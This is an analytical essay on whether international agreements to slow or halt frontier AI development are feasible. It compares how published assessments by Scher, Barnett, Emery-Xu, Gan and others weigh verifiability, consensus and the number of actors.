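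Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe what a complete halt would require. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 calculations, a limit that several models available in 2025 had already exceeded. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms and would eventually have to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries halted, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

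Finding secret facilities becomes much harder as the limit gets stricter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can mostly detect a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide it, because its cooling plant is unusually large for the building. A facility with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. If owners try to hide their facilities, inspectors can't rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

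As algorithms improve, inspectors must be able to find smaller facilities. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If a dangerous project needs 10,000 chips today, it will need about 1,100 after two years and about 120 after four. A two-year slowdown could therefore end before the smallest dangerous facility became easy to hide, but a halt of several decades would last past that point unless it also stopped algorithms from improving. This is why the draft restricts research.

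A partial slowdown needs less reliable enforcement than a permanent halt. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes capping the computing power companies use for their own research and development. A small hidden project might break such a cap without defeating its purpose, since the big companies would still be moving more slowly. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* claims that simple inspections could already make it extremely difficult to hide unapproved training runs. That may be enough for a slowdown even if it falls well short of what a permanent halt requires.

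This table shows how different minimums might change the result. The ratings are the central ones, and the minimums and pass marks are illustrative.

| | AI limit | Required for a two-year slowdown | Required for a complete halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Number of actors | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Consensus | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

With these figures, the two rules give the same verdict on each aim. The slowdown meets every minimum and its average reaches the pass mark, while the halt falls below the minimums for verifiability and consensus and its average is too low. Two analysts who seem to disagree about how to combine the ratings may therefore be judging different regimes, one a temporary slowdown and the other a permanent halt.

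The two methods agree about the slowdown only if the consensus minimum is 0.25 or lower. A low minimum is easier to justify for a slowdown, since each government gives up less and can resume development later. But both governments would still have to accept some limit, and they haven't yet. An analyst should also avoid counting the same difficulty twice. If a complete halt has to cover facilities that are harder to find, that can lower the verifiability rating or raise the minimum, but not both.

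Some proposals start with the easier aim and work up. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their full agreement doesn't exist, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Within the United States, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which it describes as relatively simple to enforce, then moves to more effective measures that are harder to carry out. An analyst who judged these first steps by the minimums for a complete halt would reject them, even though they are partly meant to build the consensus that a later agreement would need.

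## Which rule published assessments of AI use

Researchers who assess whether AI is governable rarely say how they combine the factors, so readers have to infer the rule from the wording. "Only if" and "cannot without" suggest a necessary condition, while "more likely" and "best chance" suggest a matter of degree. This wording is unreliable, because people often call a factor essential when they mean it is very important. A better test is whether the researchers ever let strength in other factors make up for its absence.

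Scharre and Lamberth call clarity "essential", but they accept that the small number of parties to the US–Soviet treaties made up for the treaties' complicated rules, so clarity is not strictly necessary in their account. Verification comes closer to being necessary, at least where restraint depends on reciprocity.

They conclude that a ban on all military uses of AI is "likely infeasible" but that limits on specific uses may be possible. AI is so widely available that many actors would have to comply with a general ban. "No AI" is also a much vaguer rule than "no gas", and a state could update a weapon's software as soon as the inspectors left. A checklist and a strict rule would both reject the ban, because it does badly on clarity, number of actors and verifiability.

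Changing what the limit covers would help more than changing the rule. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about drone swarms could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software, because outsiders can see a drone's size but not its code. Their paper dates from October 2022 and is about weapons, so its expectation that many actors will be involved is weak evidence about a limit on the largest models today.

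### Verification as a foundation

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues wrote that "effective verification will likely be a necessary foundation for any international agreement" on AI. They base this on AI's potential strategic value, which suggests that verification matters less for uses of AI that no government considers strategically valuable.

They don't judge whether such an agreement is feasible, so using another rule wouldn't overturn a verdict, but it would change how to read their advice. They also suggest that an agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications of AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency supports peaceful nuclear energy. On a checklist, generous benefits could make up for poor inspections. If verification is a necessary condition, they couldn't, because benefits may persuade governments to join but can't show any government whether the others are cheating.

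Wasil and colleagues also expect governments to accept more openness when they see more danger. If they are right, greater consensus would make verification easier in practice, and an analyst who rated consensus and verification independently would miss the connection.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) is more pessimistic. It says the success of any arms control agreement is "contingent upon all participants cooperating", and that persuading every country with advanced AI and military capabilities to open up its military systems seems, at present, "an insurmountable hurdle". Under the strict rule, that hurdle alone is enough to reject an agreement. A checklist would probably lead to the same result, because the paper also lists many necessary actors and predicts that verification will be harder than for biological weapons. But the paper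 presents the difficulty as a reason for more urgency, so its pessimism about the present isn't advice to give up.

### Three features joined by "and"

Vermeer concluded in 2024 that AI "may be suited to" an international structure like the nuclear one if it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that others can monitor and control. This describes a combination of features that may be enough. It leaves open whether AI with only two of them could also suit a nuclear-style regime, although the "and" makes all three look like necessary conditions.

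The advice on other kinds of AI makes the strict reading more plausible. Vermeer suggests genetic engineering as a possible model for AI that is accessible but may pose great risks. A technology that lacks one feature therefore gets a different kind of regime and need not be called ungovernable.

Suppose a dangerous AI model still runs on chips that governments can track, but has become cheap to acquire and use. A checklist that requires only two of the three features would still favor following the example of nuclear governance. The strict reading, which requires all three, would point towards genetic engineering, where scientists did much of the governing themselves. The choice of rule could soon matter in practice if open-weight models keep getting cheaper to run.

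### When one great power can refuse

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares several ways to govern AI. Under "verifiable limits", every country would accept a cap on development and let others check that it complied. Under a non-proliferation regime, the leading powers could go on developing AI but would keep it from spreading, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty tries to do with nuclear weapons.

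Their case against verifiable limits relies mainly on necessary conditions. If one great power refused monitoring, "global cooperation would likely fail". They also argue that great powers have never clearly limited the development of a potent military technology unless it had a substitute. If a substitute is always required, AI does not meet the condition, because it has no obvious one.

The historical evidence is too thin to support a general rule. Few technologies have been both powerful and irreplaceable, so the lack of a precedent among them isn't surprising. Emery-Xu and colleagues also dismiss the apparent counterexamples, including the missile defences that Scharre and Lamberth count as a Cold War success, partly by arguing that the weapons weren't worth much. If an analyst decides how valuable a weapon was after states have given it up, hardly any case could refute the claim. Emery-Xu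 and colleagues stop short of claiming a general rule, saying it is "too soon to tell" which approach is most feasible for AI and noting that intelligent technology has no precedent either.

When they compare the approaches, they weigh advantages instead. They see non-proliferation as the most feasible multilateral option because it has the strongest precedent, needs less intrusive monitoring, preserves the leading powers' advantage and requires less initial agreement. But they insist that it will fail unless the major powers make it a priority.

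A checklist might rate verifiable limits more favourably, since Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a chip supply chain with few suppliers. Non-proliferation would probably still rank first, but it has a different aim and wouldn't stop the United States and China from racing each other.

Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, published an undated analysis that cites spending forecasts for 2026, so it probably comes from late 2025 or early 2026. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty and that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, so enforceable agreements are "politically untenable for both countries at present". It also says international agreements "cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk", which makes that part of consensus a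 necessary condition.

Chatham House's reasoning is closer to a sum. It describes weak international institutions, companies that far outspend their regulators and declining agreement on basic facts. "Taken together", these barriers and the deadlock between Washington and Beijing make binding coordination look difficult or impossible. AI would also fail a checklist of those four items, because all four are unfavourable. It could pass only if the analyst added favourable factors that Chatham House leaves out, such as the small number of chip makers. So the choice of factors affects this verdict more than the choice of rule does.

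China's objection also does not cover all verification. Inspectors can count chips without seeing a model's weights. An analyst who requires verification but allows any adequate method could therefore accept China's objection without ruling out a limit on computing power.

### Assessments that assume the political will

Some of the more favourable assessments contain little about whether governments want limits, usually because they address a narrower question. The omission does not imply that consensus is unimportant. The Oxford Martin report by Harack and colleagues examines whether parties could verify an agreement after five years of serious effort, so its "Yes" for rules on data centres covers one factor and assumes that governments make the effort.

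Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, goes further, assuming that the NATO countries and China have already signed and asking when they should relax the limits. Given that assumption of consensus, the central AI ratings for the other two factors would pass under either rule.

Finke says an exit condition should accurately reflect whether the risk has fallen, preserve the signatories' sovereignty, be easy to verify and have a good precedent. Finke expects signatories to care less about the last three the more strongly they believe in the danger. Verifiability here means whether everyone can tell that it is time to relax the limits, not whether a rival is cheating. Still, Finke's expectation makes the weight on one factor depend on the level of another, which a checklist with fixed weights can't represent.

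Scher and colleagues, who in November 2025 drafted the agreement for a complete halt, believe that it would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but that the political will does not yet exist. They call the United States and China essential and expect them to bring in nearly all other countries with benefits, diplomatic pressure or sanctions. Pressure can therefore replace consensus among smaller states, but not between the United States and China.

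Political will is still necessary despite the word "yet". A verdict under a strict rule applies to a particular date, and Scher and colleagues accept the unfavourable verdict for 2025 while preparing for a year when it might change. They would be denying that political will is necessary only if they thought good enough technology could make a halt work without it.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), published in August, lists 15 developments that could take away governments' option of restraining AI, such as untracked chips, better algorithms and a war between the United States and China. Much of the paper follows a strict rule, under which every necessary condition must be met. Limits on training compute, for example, "will only be effective if two conditions hold": training an advanced model must require large, monitored clusters, and any model below the limit must be harmless enough.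 Barnett also warns that governments could lose the option even if they all agreed by then that they needed it, so consensus can't make up for a technical failure.

Other items on the list would make the option harder to carry out without eliminating it. If governments don't trust the devices that monitor chips, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, though they would lose the economic benefits of the AI they already have. This distinction matters because the list is long. If any one of the 15 developments were enough to eliminate the option, and each had an independent 5% chance of happening in the next few years, the chance of losing the option would be about 54%. That figure would be hard to defend, because several of the developments have remedies and many are connected.

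Barnett also rates how easily governments could reverse each development.

| How easy to reverse | Number of developments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 4 | States refuse international verification; AI companies gain political influence |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips spread too widely to track; society comes to depend on AI |
| Almost impossible | 5 | Algorithms keep improving; someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

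A refusal to accept verification is among the easiest obstacles to reverse. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today but might if they came to see it as the way to avoid a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat all missing conditions alike, since governments can prepare while they wait for consensus, but a technical condition, once lost, may never return.

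Barnett concludes that governments can still preserve the option if they act soon. A checklist would probably lead to the same conclusion about the present, but it would represent the loss of the option as gradual, whereas under a strict rule a single development could end it.

### When the aim or the date changes the verdict

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more doubtful about limits on capability. They describe a series of hurdles. States would have to be able to verify an agreement and then accept the monitoring. Even if they did both, better algorithms would probably let someone build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. In their argument, success at the first two hurdles can't outweigh failure at the third, as it could on a checklist, at least for a limit meant to last.

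They are more hopeful about joint research on AI safety, which "might succeed even if other initiatives fail". They expect it to improve the chance that whoever deploys superintelligence first knows how to align it, or make it act as people intend. They don't say why joint research would be easier, but a likely reason is that a government can benefit from shared safety research even if its partner keeps racing. Such research also needs less verification than a cap and can help even if some countries don't take part.

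A November paper by the economist Li Gan shows what a mixed rule looks like in a formal model. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Either could resume development in secret, so both need enough monitoring to deter the other. The pause can hold when

cost of the monitoring needed ≤ the smaller of the two countries' gains from pausing

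Factors can compensate for one another within this formula. Cheaper monitoring, for example, can make up for having less time to react to cheating. But a large gain for one country can't make up for a loss to the other, because the loser would refuse to take part. A gain for each country is therefore a necessary condition. An analyst who averaged the two countries' gains could approve a pause that one of them would reject.

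The verdict also depends on how long the pause has lasted, because computing power keeps growing and lets a cheat catch up faster. In Gan's example, a follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it broke the agreement at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it did so two years later. Monitoring becomes too expensive once that time falls below 6.89 months.

| Version of the example | How long the pause can hold |
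|---|---|
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |

The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a five-year (60-month) pause, longer than any of these. The exact numbers of months mean little, because Gan assumes the countries' payoffs and takes many of the other numbers from a scenario. "Can hold" means only that a pause is possible in the model, since the countries could still race even when both would gain from pausing.

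The model counts the resources that monitoring takes but leaves out the danger of revealing secrets, which Chatham House describes as the main Chinese objection. If a government gave the risk of exposure as much weight as those resources, its total cost of monitoring would double, which in the example prevents cooperation from the start.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The table shows whether a different rule would change each verdict, keeping the authors' ratings and aims as far as they can be found in the texts.

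| Assessment | Year | What it judges | Would the other rule change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre and Lamberth | 2022 | Ban on all military AI | No |
| Wasil and colleagues | 2024 | How to design an agreement | No overall verdict |
| Vermeer | 2024 | Which past regime to imitate | Yes, for AI with two of the three features |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | 2024 | Verifiable limits on all powers | Possibly |
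| Harack and colleagues | 2025 | Whether parties could verify an agreement | No overall verdict |
| Scher and colleagues | 2025 | Complete halt | Possibly, if technical strength outweighed missing will |
| Chatham House | Undated | Enforceable agreement | No, given the barriers it lists |
| *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* | 2026 | Arms control for military AI | Probably not |
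| Finke | 2026 | When to relax limits | No overall verdict |
| Barnett | 2026 | Keeping the option of restraint | Not today, but perhaps later |
| Rendall and colleagues | 2026 | Lasting limits on capability | Possibly |
| Gan | 2026 | Pause by two countries | Yes, if one country's gain could offset the other's loss |

Nine of the twelve assessments reach an overall verdict, and a different rule could change about five of those verdicts now. But the choice of rule explains little of why these authors disagree, because none of them uses a pure checklist. Most treat the consent of the United States and China as something nothing else can replace. That agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because some of the assessments share authors. Peter Barnett also worked on the papers by Wasil and colleagues and Scher and colleagues, and Robert Trager worked on both the Oxford Martin report and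 the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from assessing different aims. Someone could consistently reject both a ban on all military AI and a permanent halt while supporting a pause of a year or two and joint safety research. Differences in dates explain some of the rest. Chatham House and Scher and colleagues agree that the political will is currently missing, though Chatham House expects that changing this may take a crisis.

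Some of the ratings are disputed. Chatham House describes the United States and China as competing intensely for supremacy in AI, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, citing its public statements and the lack of nuclear-style secrecy. If they are right, consensus may be easier to build than Chatham House suggests.

Another dispute is whether great powers will accept intrusive inspections. Emery-Xu and colleagues see no precedent, while Barnett cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons. Barnett has the better case on inspections, because START I allowed each side to keep inspectors at certain sites around the clock. But those treaties capped weapons that both sides already had in large numbers, so they are a weaker precedent for stopping the development of something new.

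The rule probably matters more to readers who combine these findings themselves. Someone could conclude that AI is governable from the Oxford Martin report's "Yes" and the claim that a halt is technically sufficient. That reader would be using an additive checklist, which neither publication does, and letting technical strength make up for missing political will.
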